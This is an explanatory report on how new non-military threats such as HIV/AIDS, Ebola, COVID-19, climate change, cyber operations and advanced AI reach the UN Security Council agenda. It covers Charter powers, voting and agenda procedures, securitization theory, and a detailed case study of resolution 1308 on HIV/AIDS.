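# Climate, pandemics and cyber as precedents for new threats on the UN Security Council agenda

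## What the Security Council can do about a new kind of threat

The United Nations Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security. Its fifteen members can make decisions that bind every UN member state, impose sanctions and authorise the use of force. Governments gave the Council these powers in 1945 mainly to deal with war between states. Since 2000 they have also asked it to deal with HIV/AIDS, Ebola, COVID-19, climate change and cyber operations, with very uneven results. The Council found the 2014 Ebola outbreak to be a threat to international peace and security, but it has debated cyber operations for years without agreeing a text. In September 2026 it held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their likely successors).

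### Members and votes

The United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, gives China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States permanent seats on the Council. The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, elects the other ten members for two-year terms, and they cannot serve consecutive terms. The presidency rotates monthly among all fifteen members in English alphabetical order. An elected member therefore holds it once or twice in a term, which leaves little time to establish a new subject.

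Article 27 of the UN Charter sets two voting rules. A procedural decision, such as adopting a meeting's agenda, needs nine votes out of fifteen, and no member can veto it. Every other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". This requirement is the source of the veto, a word the Charter doesn't use, and it means that one permanent member can defeat a draft with fourteen supporters by voting no. By long practice, the Council treats a permanent member's abstention as concurrence, so a permanent member that dislikes a text can let it pass without endorsing it.

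By March 2019 the Soviet Union and Russia had cast 141 vetoes, the United States 85, the United Kingdom 32, France 18 and China 14, according to *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), a guide by the New York organisation Security Council Report. France and the United Kingdom have not cast a veto since 1989. These totals exclude what diplomats call the hidden veto, where a permanent member makes its opposition known and the sponsor never puts the draft to a vote. Elected members can also block a draft together, because it needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and fails if seven members vote against it or abstain.

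Article 27 also requires a Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling that dispute peacefully. A member accused of a cyberattack, for example, would have to abstain from such a vote. But no member has abstained on this ground since 1960, and the permanent members have little reason to revive a rule that would limit their use of the veto.

### What the Charter allows

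In Article 24 of the UN Charter, the member states give the Council "primary responsibility" for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. This responsibility is not exclusive, since the General Assembly may discuss the same questions. In Article 25, the member states promise to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council's powers depend on which chapter of the Charter it is using.

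Chapter VI is about settling disputes peacefully. Its most relevant provision here is Article 34, which allows the Council to investigate any dispute, or any situation that might cause friction between states, to determine whether its continuation "is likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security". That threshold is low and can be met before any fighting starts. The Council's powers under Chapter VI are correspondingly mild, and consist mostly of making recommendations.

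Chapter VII of the UN Charter sets out the Council's enforcement powers. To use them, the Council first determines under Article 39 that something threatens the peace, that someone has already broken it, or that a state has committed aggression. A threat to the peace is the loosest of these findings. The Council can then make recommendations or impose measures that states must obey. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as requiring states to cut trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations with the target. Article 42 covers military action. An Article 39 finding does not by itself require states to do anything, and the Council can make one without taking further action.

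Article 2(7) explains why governments nonetheless fight over the finding. It bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", with one exception, for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. How a country runs its hospitals, power stations or software companies would ordinarily be its own business. If the Council finds a threat to the peace and orders measures in response, that defence falls away. (How far the law limits the Council in doing this is a dispute of its own.)

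The Charter's drafters never defined "international peace and security", and *The UN Security Council and Climate Change* (Security Council Report, 2021) argues that it is up to the Council to determine what the phrase covers. The study quotes Edward Luck, a UN scholar. In Luck's view, the "disputes" and "situations" of Article 34 included economic, social and human rights matters from the start, because several delegations at the founding conference in San Francisco had stressed the economic and social roots of conflict. The Council once applied "threat to the peace" largely to conflicts between states, but has since extended it to civil conflicts, human rights violations, terrorism and pandemics.

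Determinations under Articles 34 and 39 are "fundamentally political rather than strictly legal in character", according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). In practice, a government presenting a new threat needs nine votes and no veto, but does not have to meet a standard of proof. Good evidence helps, but a permanent member can accept every fact about a danger and still argue that another body should handle it.

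### The 1992 statement

The Council's broadest statement on non-military threats dates from 31 January 1992, when it met for the first time at the level of heads of state and government. Prime Minister John Major of the United Kingdom chaired the meeting and read out the statement at its close. In the text, published as the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1992), the members declared that "non-military sources of instability in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields" had "become threats to peace and security".

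Supporters of a wider role for the Council often quote this sentence, and Security Council Report quotes it in its discussion of climate change. In the next sentence, however, the members gave the job of solving these problems to the UN membership as a whole, "working through the appropriate bodies", which reads more like a referral than a claim of authority. They went further on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, declaring that proliferation "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" and committing themselves to preventing the spread of the technology and to taking "appropriate action". The 1992 statement is therefore a real precedent for calling ecological and social problems threats, but a much weaker one for Council action on them, because the members promised action of their own only on weapons.

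### Four levels of involvement

When a minister says an issue is "on the Security Council's agenda", this can mean at least four things: the members have discussed it, made it a standing agenda item, agreed a text about it, or found it to be a threat to the peace.

**Level 1: discussion.** Members can discuss a subject in a formal or informal meeting, and there are several ways to arrange either. The discussion need not lead to any action. Security Council Report counted 23 meetings on technology themes between late 2016 and the end of 2025, nearly two-thirds of them informal. In that period the Council adopted one text on technology as a subject in its own right, a presidential statement of October 2024 on scientific developments.

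**Level 2: a standing agenda item.** Besides adopting an agenda for each formal meeting, the Council keeps a list of the matters of which it is "seized", meaning that it has taken them up and not yet disposed of them. The UN Security Council's *Summary statement by the Secretary-General* (2025) lists 65 such items as of 7 June 2025, including women and peace and security, children and armed conflict, small arms, and terrorism. The list also includes the Hyderabad question, which the Council last discussed in May 1949. An item that the Council has not discussed for three years comes off the list unless a member state asks to keep it, so evidently at least one state has kept asking to retain the Hyderabad question. HIV/AIDS, Ebola, COVID-19, climate change and cyber operations have no items of their own.

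The Council can discuss a subject that has no agenda item of its own, because it has broad items that fit almost anything. It held its open debates on cyber threats under "Maintenance of international peace and security". But Security Council Report found that, without a dedicated item or a regular reporting cycle, attention to technology has depended on whether the member holding the presidency cared about it.

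**Level 3: an agreed text.** The Council as a body, not just some of its members, issues a text on the subject.

**Level 4: a threat finding.** The Council determines that the matter is a threat to the peace, in the language of Article 39. The title of a meeting does not amount to such a finding. On 5 January 2026 the Council met under the item "Threats to international peace and security" to discuss the American military operation that had removed President Nicolás Maduro from Venezuela two days earlier. Colombia, one of five new Council members (UN Transcripts, *Threats to international peace and security*, 2026), had asked for the meeting (Security Council Report, *February 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). The meeting was a briefing, in which members heard speakers and made statements, and the item's title was only a heading.

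The Council can skip the second of these levels, as it has done when agreeing texts on several subjects that never had a standing item. But it can make a threat finding only in a text.

### What the texts are worth

The Council issues three main kinds of text on subjects like these. The United Nations' one-page guide, *Major types of actions taken by the Security Council*, lists the consent each one needs.

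| Text | Consent needed | Formal decision? | Usual force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Nine votes and no veto | Yes | Binding where the Council "decides"; a recommendation where it "calls upon" |
| Presidential statement | All fifteen members | Yes | Mostly political, though it can contain demands |
| Press statement | All fifteen members | No | A political signal |

The Security Council's stronger instruments tend to need the consent of fewer members. A resolution, the strongest, can pass with nine of the fifteen votes, provided that no permanent member votes against it. A presidential statement needs the agreement of all fifteen, so even an elected member, which has no veto over resolutions, can block one.

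The last column needs a caveat. Sievers and Daws (2016) point out in *Presidential statements adopted in 2015 which contain mandatory language* that, in strict law, the format of a decision makes no difference. The Charter refers to "decisions" and never uses the word "resolution", so only the content matters. They list seven presidential statements from 2015 alone in which the Council made demands, including one telling the armed group Boko Haram to stop fighting and release the 276 schoolgirls it had abducted in Chibok. They concede that most mandatory provisions are in resolutions, because governments widely believe that a resolution carries more weight.

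Not every Security Council resolution is binding. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice said that whether a resolution is binding should be judged from its language, the discussions that led to it and the Charter provisions the Council invoked. A single resolution can contain both binding paragraphs and paragraphs that only urge action.

A presidential statement takes more consent than a resolution and usually has less force. It probably still appeals because the lower stakes make consent easier to get and because nobody has to vote in public. Similarly, although presidential and press statements both need the agreement of all fifteen members, the Council often falls back on a press statement when it cannot agree on anything more formal, as Security Council Report observed in *In Hindsight* (2012).

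### Securitization

When governments bring such subjects to the Council, they attempt what scholars of international relations call securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the idea in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the main text of what became known as the Copenhagen School. In their account, a speaker first presents something as a threat to the survival of some valued object, such as a state or a population. If an audience accepts the claim, the speaker is free to use exceptional measures that normal politics would not have allowed. On this view, security is not simply a fact about the world, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) stresses the danger that the security label will license excessive responses outside ordinary legal and political control.

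The 1998 book is ambiguous about what securitization is. In one passage, quoted by the academic website E-International Relations, a speaker securitizes an issue just by saying the words, as one makes a bet or a promise. Elsewhere, as *WMD, WMD, WMD*, a critical article on the theory, points out, the book describes a two-stage process in which the speaker argues and a "significant audience" then becomes convinced. If the words are enough, any minister who has called climate change an existential threat in the Council chamber has securitized it, but if the audience has to agree, most of those speeches were failed attempts.

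The version of securitization theory that requires an audience to accept the claim is more useful for studying the Council, because there are records of whether its fifteen members consent to a text. A speech in a debate is only an attempt to win acceptance, which the literature calls a securitizing move. Evidence of acceptance would be a resolution or presidential statement in which the members adopt the speaker's claim as their own. Their explanations of vote can show whether they agreed to the claim or to something else in the text. An abstention is weak evidence because it shows only that a member was willing to let the text through.

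It is harder to judge whether a measure is exceptional. Sanctions or other binding duties under Chapter VII would clearly qualify, and a new kind of UN mission arguably would too. If the Council called something a threat and then asked governments to do what a UN health or environment agency had already recommended, that would barely qualify, if at all. A subject can therefore reach level 4 without full securitization, because the Council may accept that it is a threat and then take no exceptional measures. Whether a security framing is worth its drawbacks is a separate question.

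### Where the five cases stand

The Council's exact wording affects the level at which each case is placed. In 2014 the Council determined that the extent of the Ebola outbreak "constituted" a threat to international peace and security, which is the language of Article 39. In 2020 it described COVID-19 as "likely to endanger" international peace and security, which is the language of Chapter VI. COVID-19 therefore stays at level 3, even though it was by far the larger outbreak.

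| Subject | Highest level reached | Date | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | 3, agreed text | July 2000 | Resolution 1308: the pandemic, if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security |
| Ebola | 4, threat finding | September 2014 | Resolution 2177: the extent of the outbreak in Africa is a threat to international peace and security |
| COVID-19 | 3, agreed text | July 2020 | Resolution 2532: the pandemic is likely to endanger international peace and security |
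| Climate change | 3, agreed text | July 2011 | Presidential statement: its possible effects may, in the long run, aggravate existing threats |
| Cyber operations | 1, discussion | June 2021 and June 2024 | Two high-level open debates, and no text on the subject as such by March 2026 |

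## Choosing a route to a first discussion

A government that wants the Council to take up a new threat first has to get it discussed. The table lists seven ways to do this, from the least to the most formal. Opponents can do little to stop an informal meeting, but it leaves almost nothing to cite later. A formal meeting goes into the UN's published record, but opponents can try to block it with a vote on the agenda.

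| Route | Who can start it | Whose consent it needs | Record | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arria-formula meeting | Any Council member | Nobody's | No official record, though the host may circulate a summary | Members stay away or send junior staff |
| "Any other business" in closed consultations | Any Council member | Nobody's, by custom | Nothing public | The exchange is brief and has no effect outside the room |
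| Informal interactive dialogue | The President or another member | In practice, the members' general agreement | Nothing public | A member objects, or nobody follows up |
| Signature event | The member holding the presidency | Nine votes if a member objects | Verbatim record | The next President drops the subject |
| Letter under Article 35 | Any UN member state | Nine votes if a member objects | The letter, and a verbatim record if the Council meets | Too few Council members support the request |
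| General Assembly referral under Article 11(3) | The General Assembly | An Assembly vote, then nine Council votes if a member objects | Assembly resolution, and a verbatim record if the Council meets | It is slow, and the Council can ignore the request |
| Secretary-General's letter under Article 99 | The Secretary-General | Nine votes if a member objects | The letter, and a verbatim record if the Council meets | A veto stops any text that follows |

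### Informal formats

The Arria-formula meeting, an informal gathering hosted by one or more Council members, dates from 1992. A Bosnian Croat priest wanted to tell the members about the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina, but the Council had no suitable format for a confidential briefing by someone from civil society (Security Council Report, 2025). Venezuela's ambassador, Diego Arria, arranged a private gathering, and the format took his name. It isn't a meeting of the Council, so the members don't adopt an agenda and opponents can't use a vote on the agenda to block the discussion.

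This makes the Arria-formula meeting a useful fallback when a formal briefing is blocked. In March 2018, seven Council members asked for a formal briefing on Syria by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. Russia and China objected, and the request got eight votes, one short of the nine it needed. The High Commissioner gave the briefing immediately afterwards at a hastily convened Arria-formula meeting (Sievers and Daws 2025, *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*). Members could still hear the briefing, although it was not part of the Council's official record.

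Closed consultations are private meetings of the fifteen members, and any of them can raise a subject there under "any other business". This route suits a sudden event, such as a new outbreak, better than a long campaign. No outside state attends, and there is no public record. In June 2026 a group of 27 states that campaigns for a more open Council asked for greater transparency about these discussions, according to UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026). A government trying to establish a new subject gains little from closed consultations because it cannot quote what was said, but it can find out privately who would object to a public discussion.

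An informal interactive dialogue is also closed, but outsiders can take part. The Council created the format in 2008 to discuss the International Criminal Court's case against Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, with the African Union and the League of Arab States. In 2009 it used the format to discuss Sri Lanka, which was not on its agenda, and Security Council Report cites this as an example of the Council's freedom to invent formats as needed. Members can also use a dialogue for broad themes. In December 2025 they held one on youth, peace and security with the chair of the Peacebuilding Commission, a UN advisory body.

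### The presidency and the umbrella item

Formal meetings follow the Council's provisional rules of procedure, which it adopted in 1946 and has amended eleven times, most recently in 1982. Under rule 1, the President can call a meeting whenever he or she thinks it necessary. Rule 7 seems to restrict the agenda to unfinished or deferred business and to matters that states, UN organs or the Secretary-General have raised in writing. In practice, most items now come from informal agreement among the members, who settle a calendar at the start of each presidency (Sievers and Daws, 2019, *Which of the Council's Rules of Procedure have been implicitly modified*).

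The member holding the presidency leads this planning and usually reserves one meeting, known as a signature event, for a subject of its own. The meeting is usually held under the umbrella item "Maintenance of international peace and security". Even a President has few places in the calendar for a new theme. China's signature event in February 2025, on multilateralism and global governance, was the only open debate among that month's 17 formal meetings, according to the UN Security Council's *Assessment of the work of the Security Council* (2025). During Malta's presidency in April 2024, 22 of the 29 public meetings were briefings and only three were debates of any kind (UN Security Council, 2024).

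Several days before a themed meeting, the President usually circulates a concept note, a short paper setting out the subject and the questions for speakers. Rule 8 calls for three days' notice of the agenda except in urgent cases, but the formal agenda now normally goes out only the day before, so in practice the concept note gives members their notice. It also lets the sponsor define the problem before anyone else speaks. A careful sponsor will probably use it to explain why the subject belongs in the Council and what other UN bodies are already doing.

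Using the umbrella item lets the sponsor avoid an argument about creating a new item, but the subject gets no formal standing. When the Council holds a formal meeting under a new agenda item, that item automatically joins the list of matters of which the Council is seized, as Sievers and Daws (2015) explain in *Procedural vote on new DPRK agenda item*. A meeting under the umbrella item adds nothing to the list.

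The monthly calendar, officially the provisional programme of work, is not binding. A place on it does not guarantee a meeting, and opponents cannot prevent meetings by refusing to approve it. Russia and China blocked the programme for March 2026, but the Council still met that month on a subject they opposed, as TASS reported in *Russia, China oppose holding UNSC meeting to discuss Sanctions Committee report*.

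### Requests that the President must accept

A government without the presidency can ask for a formal meeting under *Chapter I* of the Council's rules of procedure. Under rule 2, the President "shall call a meeting" at the request of any Council member. Rule 3 creates the same duty when a state brings a dispute or situation to the Council under Article 35 of the Charter, when the General Assembly refers a matter, or when the Secretary-General acts under Article 99.

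Any UN member can write to the Council under Article 35, and its letter can stay on the agenda for years. Ukraine was not on the Council when its ambassador wrote to the President on 28 February 2014, but "Letter dated 28 February 2014 from the Permanent Representative of Ukraine" became an established agenda item. Ukraine was writing about an immediate crisis on its own territory, but a state worried about a global hazard has to argue that the hazard is a "situation" under Article 34, meaning that it might lead to friction between states. A state outside the Council also has no vote there, so it will usually do better to find a member willing to request the discussion.

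Article 11(3) allows the General Assembly to draw the Council's attention to a dangerous situation. The case of North Korea in 2014 shows what this can add to a request from Council members. On 5 December, ten members asked under rule 2 for a meeting on human rights there. By convention, the Council meets within two days if a request says "urgent" and within a day if it says "immediate", though it has not always done so. The ten used neither word, and the Council met eleven working days later. In the meantime, the Assembly voted by 116 to 20, with 53 abstentions, to send the Council the report of a UN inquiry. It also encouraged the Council to consider referring North Korea to the International Criminal Court and imposing targeted sanctions.

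China objected that the Council was not the place for human rights issues. Australia replied that the abuses were too grave for informal or ad hoc treatment. The Council adopted the agenda by eleven votes to two, heard two briefings and a round of statements, and took neither of the steps the Assembly had suggested. The Assembly's vote showed wide support among governments, but the ten members had already asked for the meeting and had enough votes to hold it.

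Article 99 is the only route that does not need a government to start it. It lets the Secretary-General bring to the Council "any matter" that in his or her opinion may threaten international peace and security. This wording is broader than the "dispute or situation" of Article 35, so it better fits a disease or a technology. Secretaries-General have used the power sparingly because they need the permanent members' cooperation and because the power loses force with repetition. António Guterres invoked it over Gaza on 6 December 2023. The Council met two days later, and the United States vetoed the draft resolution calling for a ceasefire.

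### When a member objects

Sievers and Daws (2024) explain in *Two procedural votes on the agenda during March 2024 raise several contentious issues* that the President's duty to call a meeting only requires opening it. Rule 9 makes adopting the agenda the first business, and members can't do anything else until they have adopted it. Normally the President announces the agenda, nobody comments and the meeting continues. But any member can object and ask for a procedural vote, where the veto does not apply. The Council has never set criteria for which subjects are valid, so each member votes as it likes. Agenda votes stopped meetings on Tunisia in 1952 and Morocco in 1953.

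Sievers and Daws list 32 procedural votes between 2000 and August 2025, 19 of them on adopting the agenda. Four of those 19 were Russian protests in March 2024, and all fifteen members voted in favour each time. Of the other fifteen meetings, ten went ahead and five did not. Five of the ten successful agendas had exactly nine votes in favour, so one fewer would have stopped the meeting.

The table gives a selection and adds two votes from 2026.

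| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | Did the meeting go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | Zimbabwe | 9 | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| September 2006 | Myanmar | 10 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| December 2014 | North Korea, human rights | 11 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| March 2018 | Syria, human rights briefing | 8 | 4 | 3 | No |
| January 2022 | Ukraine | 10 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 25 March 2024 | Anniversary of NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia | 3 | 0 | 12 | No |
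| 28 March 2024 | The same anniversary | 6 | 0 | 9 | No |
| March 2026 | Iran sanctions | 11 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| June 2026 | Iran sanctions | 11 | 2 | 2 | Yes |

Russia's attempts to discuss the NATO anniversary failed although no member voted against them. An agenda item needs nine votes in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Russia made its second request under a different umbrella item, "Maintenance of international peace and security". It gained three votes but still lost, because France and the United States objected to the subject, whatever its heading. Wording can matter in other cases. In 2018 the Council rejected a Russian agenda containing the phrase "Violation of the borders of the Russian Federation", which prejudged the dispute. It then immediately discussed the same events under a neutral heading.

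Myanmar's case shows that winning a procedural vote may lead to little Council action. The United States asked for the September 2006 meeting, and China and Qatar objected. Security Council Report's *The Procedural Vote from 1992 on* lists China, Congo, Qatar and Russia as voting against, with Tanzania abstaining. The ten votes in favour put Myanmar on the list of matters of which the Council is seized. In January 2007 China and Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the country, and the Council did not adopt one on the situation there until December 2022. According to the UN, Myanmar's delegate was still complaining to the General Assembly in June 2026 that "de facto vetoes" had paralysed the Council's work on the country.

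On 31 January 2022 the United States asked the Council to discuss Russia's military build-up on Ukraine's border. Russia immediately called for a vote on whether to hold the public meeting, which it described as "megaphone diplomacy". Ten members voted to go ahead, China and Russia voted against, and Gabon, India and Kenya abstained. Members made statements but did not agree on a text. Russia invaded on 24 February and vetoed a draft resolution on the invasion the next day.

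Two days after that veto, *Security Council resolution 2623 (2022)* (UN Security Council, 2022) called an emergency special session of the General Assembly on Ukraine. Eleven members voted in favour, Russia voted against, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Russia could not veto the resolution because the Council treats calling such a session as procedural. Nine members can therefore send a blocked subject to the Assembly, as well as discuss it themselves.

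The 2026 dispute over Iran offers the clearest comparison between agenda votes, where the veto does not apply, and votes where it does. Russia and China say that UN sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme have ended and that the Council has finished with the subject. They lost an agenda vote on it in March by eleven to two with two abstentions, and another on 9 June, when the UN reported the same count. On 17 September the Council met despite another Russian objection and voted on a draft to extend the panel of experts monitoring the sanctions. The draft also got eleven votes, but Russia and China vetoed it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

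Sievers and Daws wrote in 2015 that, by long practice, members who lost a vote on an agenda item did not object to it again. That practice soon broke down. China forced further votes on North Korea in 2015, 2016 and 2017, and China and Russia forced another in 2024. The agenda passed with the minimum nine votes in 2015 and 2016. Since five elected members leave the Council every year, a sponsor can't assume last year's majority will still be there.

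Neither list of procedural votes includes a meeting on health, climate, cyber operations or AI. Together the lists cover 1992 to August 2025, so they exclude the Council's September 2026 meeting on advanced AI. Most of the contested agendas concerned a particular government that sat on the Council or had a friend there. A general debate on a theme is not directed at any particular government, and opponents can use it to say that the subject belongs elsewhere, then withhold their consent from any text. So they have little reason to force a vote that they would probably lose.

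Members sometimes force such votes anyway. The result was predictable in nearly every case, and Sievers and Daws think some governments want their opposition on the public record. A sponsor can count the likely votes in advance. If China and Russia are opposed and the other three permanent members are in favour, the sponsor needs six of the ten elected members. In theory, nine elected members could force a discussion against all five permanent members, though no procedural vote since 2000 has divided the Council that way.

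### Competition for the Council's time

Besides securing votes, a new subject has to compete with wars already on the agenda. In June 2026, Colombia's ambassador, as Council President, told the General Assembly that the Council had held 255 formal meetings, 115 rounds of closed consultations and 8 informal interactive dialogues in 2025, according to UN Transcripts. Together, that is about one and a half meetings for every working day. The ambassador also reported 139 unscheduled meetings that year, and the Council produced 44 resolutions and 8 presidential statements.

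The Council held fewer meetings in total in 2025 than in 2024, according to the UN, but Security Council Report's *Annual Report 2025* describes a significant increase in unscheduled meetings as members responded to unexpected crises. A debate on a risk that may take years to materialise is especially easy to postpone when a ceasefire has just collapsed, and the ambassadors who attend may have had little time to prepare.

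### Why elected members start most of these efforts

Elected members often take the initiative on new subjects, as they have fewer other ways to distinguish themselves. Since about 2010, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have divided among themselves the drafting of texts on most country situations. The member that leads on a subject, known as the penholder, also calls meetings and organises debates on it. Security Council Report found that this arrangement made it increasingly difficult for other members to start drafts. A new subject usually has no penholder, so an elected member can lead on it without taking work away from a permanent member.

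Election campaigns also encourage this. Governments seeking a seat have to tell other UN members what they would do with it, and a distinctive theme is a convenient answer. Estonia made cybersecurity a priority in its campaign for the 2020–2021 term, then used its June 2021 presidency to hold a debate on it. Security Council Report's *Cybersecurity* (2021) found that elected members had organised every Arria-formula meeting on cyber and related technology issues up to that point, except China's May 2021 meeting on emerging technologies. Signature events on climate change also became more common as successive members took up the subject.

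An elected member has to plan ahead because it holds only one or two presidencies in a term, whereas a permanent member will have another fifteen months later. Slovenia's second presidency came in December 2025, the last month of its term (buildingtrust.si, *Highlights of Slovenia's activities in the UN Security Council in December 2025*), so any follow-up in the Council to a debate held that month had to come from another government. An elected member with a new subject would do well to hold an Arria-formula meeting early in its term, save the signature event for a presidency that leaves time to negotiate a text, and recruit a member with a later term to continue the work.

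## Tying a disease to peacekeeping: HIV/AIDS and resolution 1308

The United States held the Council's presidency in January 2000 and devoted the month to Africa, beginning with a meeting on AIDS on 10 January. Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador to the UN, had pushed for the meeting, and Vice-President Al Gore chaired the opening. According to the UN Security Council's *4087th Meeting* (2000), Gore said that the Council was discussing a health issue as a security threat for the first time in more than 4,000 meetings. On 17 July the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1308, its first on a health issue, according to the United Nations (2000). The January meeting had treated AIDS as a threat to world security, but the resolution's requests were about training and testing peacekeepers.

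### The meeting of 10 January 2000

Holbrooke said later that at the start of January it was still uncertain whether the Council could discuss AIDS. The United States made this easier by placing "The impact of AIDS on peace and security in Africa" under an existing agenda item, "The situation in Africa", which covered a continent whose wars already took up much of the Council's time. Secretary-General Kofi Annan conceded that some people would want to leave AIDS to other UN bodies, but said the Council could hardly hold a month on Africa without discussing what Holbrooke had called the continent's number one problem.

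Gore said the meeting on Africa set a precedent for "a broader security agenda", in which he included the environment, drugs, corruption, terrorism and new pandemics. This is unlikely to have reassured governments that already thought the Council was taking over other bodies' work. He also announced that the administration would ask Congress for another $100 million to fight AIDS worldwide, bringing the total to $325 million. The president of the World Bank addressed the Council for the first time, and 26 states outside the Council asked to speak.

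The United States had not planned for the Council to adopt a text. The record of the UN Security Council's *4087th Meeting (Resumption 1)* (2000) shows Libya's ambassador warning that without practical measures the mountain would have given birth to a mouse. When he then referred to the resolution that the Council would adopt, Holbrooke corrected him, saying there would be no resolution or presidential statement that day. The British ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, was friendlier but had much the same worry, and asked how the Council would follow up. Peter Piot, head of the Joint United Nations Programme on HIV/AIDS (UNAIDS), responded with six undertakings, including a plan within two months for dealing with AIDS in emergencies and among soldiers and police. So although the Council agreed nothing, it had a reason to return to the subject.

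Several speakers doubted that AIDS belonged in the Council, though none opposed the discussion. Brazil said the international response to the epidemic was outside the Council's specific mandate but that a debate might raise awareness. Cuba called AIDS in Africa "a problem of underdevelopment, not of security". Indonesia thought the connection with security credible but said there had been little direct study of it. China and Russia, the permanent members most likely to object, did not speak.

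African governments responded differently to the American argument. Namibia, which was on the Council and had one of the worst epidemics, said that HIV/AIDS was not within the Council's purview. Its health minister nevertheless asked for a meeting on the subject every year. She thought the Council could help most by ending wars, so that African governments could spend more on health. Nigeria said that AIDS deserved as much of the Council's attention as the threat of nuclear weapons.

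Many of these governments wanted cheaper medicine above all. Uganda's health minister told the Council that antiretroviral treatment cost about $12,000 per patient per year. Treating all 2 million infected Ugandans would have cost $24 billion a year, twelve times the country's annual budget.

### From a debate to a draft

Over the next six months the Council took care to involve the UN bodies that might have accused it of encroaching on their work. Its President wrote to the President of the General Assembly on 31 January. On 28 February the Economic and Social Council, the UN's main forum for development, held a special meeting on AIDS in partnership with the Security Council's President. The General Assembly also put the epidemic on its agenda.

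On 20 March, the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations, an Assembly body, affirmed that peacekeepers needed training in HIV prevention. This endorsement was more useful to the sponsors because they could now ask the Council to support training that a committee of the wider membership had already approved.

Even so, Holbrooke recalled that in March they had wondered whether they could get AIDS into the preamble of a resolution. Jamaica supported adding a paragraph on HIV awareness to every peacekeeping resolution, which would have put the subject into country mandates without a separate resolution. The United States went on to draft a separate one. On 11 July, six days before the vote, the Council consulted the countries that supplied its peacekeepers. Canada and Ukraine praised this step because the draft concerned the contributing countries' soldiers.

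### The wording of resolution 1308

The only direct statement in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1308 (2000)* (2000) that AIDS might endanger security is in the preamble, where the Council stressed that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". The Council qualified this statement in three ways: the danger depends on a failure to act, it "may" arise, and it is a "risk" rather than a threat. The Council also left out the word "international". It later used stronger wording for both Ebola and COVID-19.

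In the preceding paragraph of the preamble, the Council recognised that violence and instability make the pandemic worse, because people flee, lose access to medical care and face a higher risk of exposure. It stated this as fact, but said only that AIDS might undermine security.

The Council also deferred a good deal to other UN bodies in the preamble. Near the top, before any mention of stability, it emphasised "the important roles of the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council". It then welcomed the Assembly's new agenda item and commended UNAIDS. It mentioned its own primary responsibility for peace and security only at the end.

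The six operative paragraphs, which set out what the Council wants done, are milder still.

| Paragraph | Addressed to | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No one in particular | Concern about the potential damage to peacekeepers' health |
| 2 | Interested member states | Encouragement to consider long-term strategies for education, voluntary testing, counselling and treatment of their personnel |
| 3 | The Secretary-General | A request for further steps towards training peacekeepers in prevention |
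| 4 | Interested member states | Encouragement to cooperate on the same policies |
| 5 | UNAIDS | Encouragement to develop its profiles of countries' policies with interested states |
| 6 | UN bodies, states, industry and others | "Keen interest" in more discussion of access to treatment, and of prevention |

The Council did not "decide" anything in these paragraphs or invoke Chapter VII. Its only request was to the Secretary-General, who was already working on the training. Because the resolution addressed "interested" states, a government that disliked it could avoid most of it.

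Speeches just before the vote suggest that an earlier draft was stronger. At the UN Security Council's *4172nd meeting* (2000), Zimbabwe's ambassador described a proposal that the Secretary-General "ensure the provision of mission-specific training for all peacekeepers". The adopted text asks him only to take "further steps towards" training. Holbrooke said that the draft asked the Secretary-General to develop ways of tracking countries' policies in their armed forces, but the closest thing in the final version is the paragraph about UNAIDS profiles. Holbrooke may have been speaking loosely, but Zimbabwe's phrase seems to come from a written draft.

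### Why all fifteen members voted for it

The Council creates UN peacekeeping missions and sets their tasks, so it could discuss the health of their personnel without taking over another body's work. Jamaica's foreign minister, who chaired the July meeting, argued that the Council had a responsibility to the extent that the epidemic could affect how well peacekeeping worked. A member could accept this argument and still believe, as the United Kingdom said it did, that the main responsibility for AIDS lay elsewhere.

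Testing was the most sensitive part of the text. Holbrooke told colleagues worried about sovereignty that the UN could not force governments to test their troops. The United States tested every soldier it sent abroad and kept those who were HIV-positive at home, but it did not ask the Council to impose that policy on others. Piot wanted testing to be voluntary for a different reason. He said there was no evidence that testing without consent achieved public health goals, and that it often drove the epidemic underground. Governments that wanted to keep control of their armies could therefore support the same wording as health officials who wanted to protect patients.

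Some states had wanted a broader resolution. Bangladesh wanted the operative part to address the wider effects of AIDS on society. Namibia, Tunisia, Malaysia and Mali all used the July meeting to ask for affordable drugs, but the Council expressed only an interest in further discussion. These states still voted for the resolution, probably because it left them free to pursue the matter elsewhere. Ukraine had already proposed a special session of the General Assembly on AIDS, and several speakers supported it. Uganda, which had no vote, said that its support depended on poor countries getting help to test and treat their soldiers, and warned that without this help a call to test whole armies "may fall on very infertile ground".

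China and Russia voted in favour but again did not speak, so the record doesn't show why. The resolution contained no binding duties, finding of a threat to peace or compulsory HIV tests for them to resist, and a veto would have meant publicly opposing HIV training for peacekeepers.

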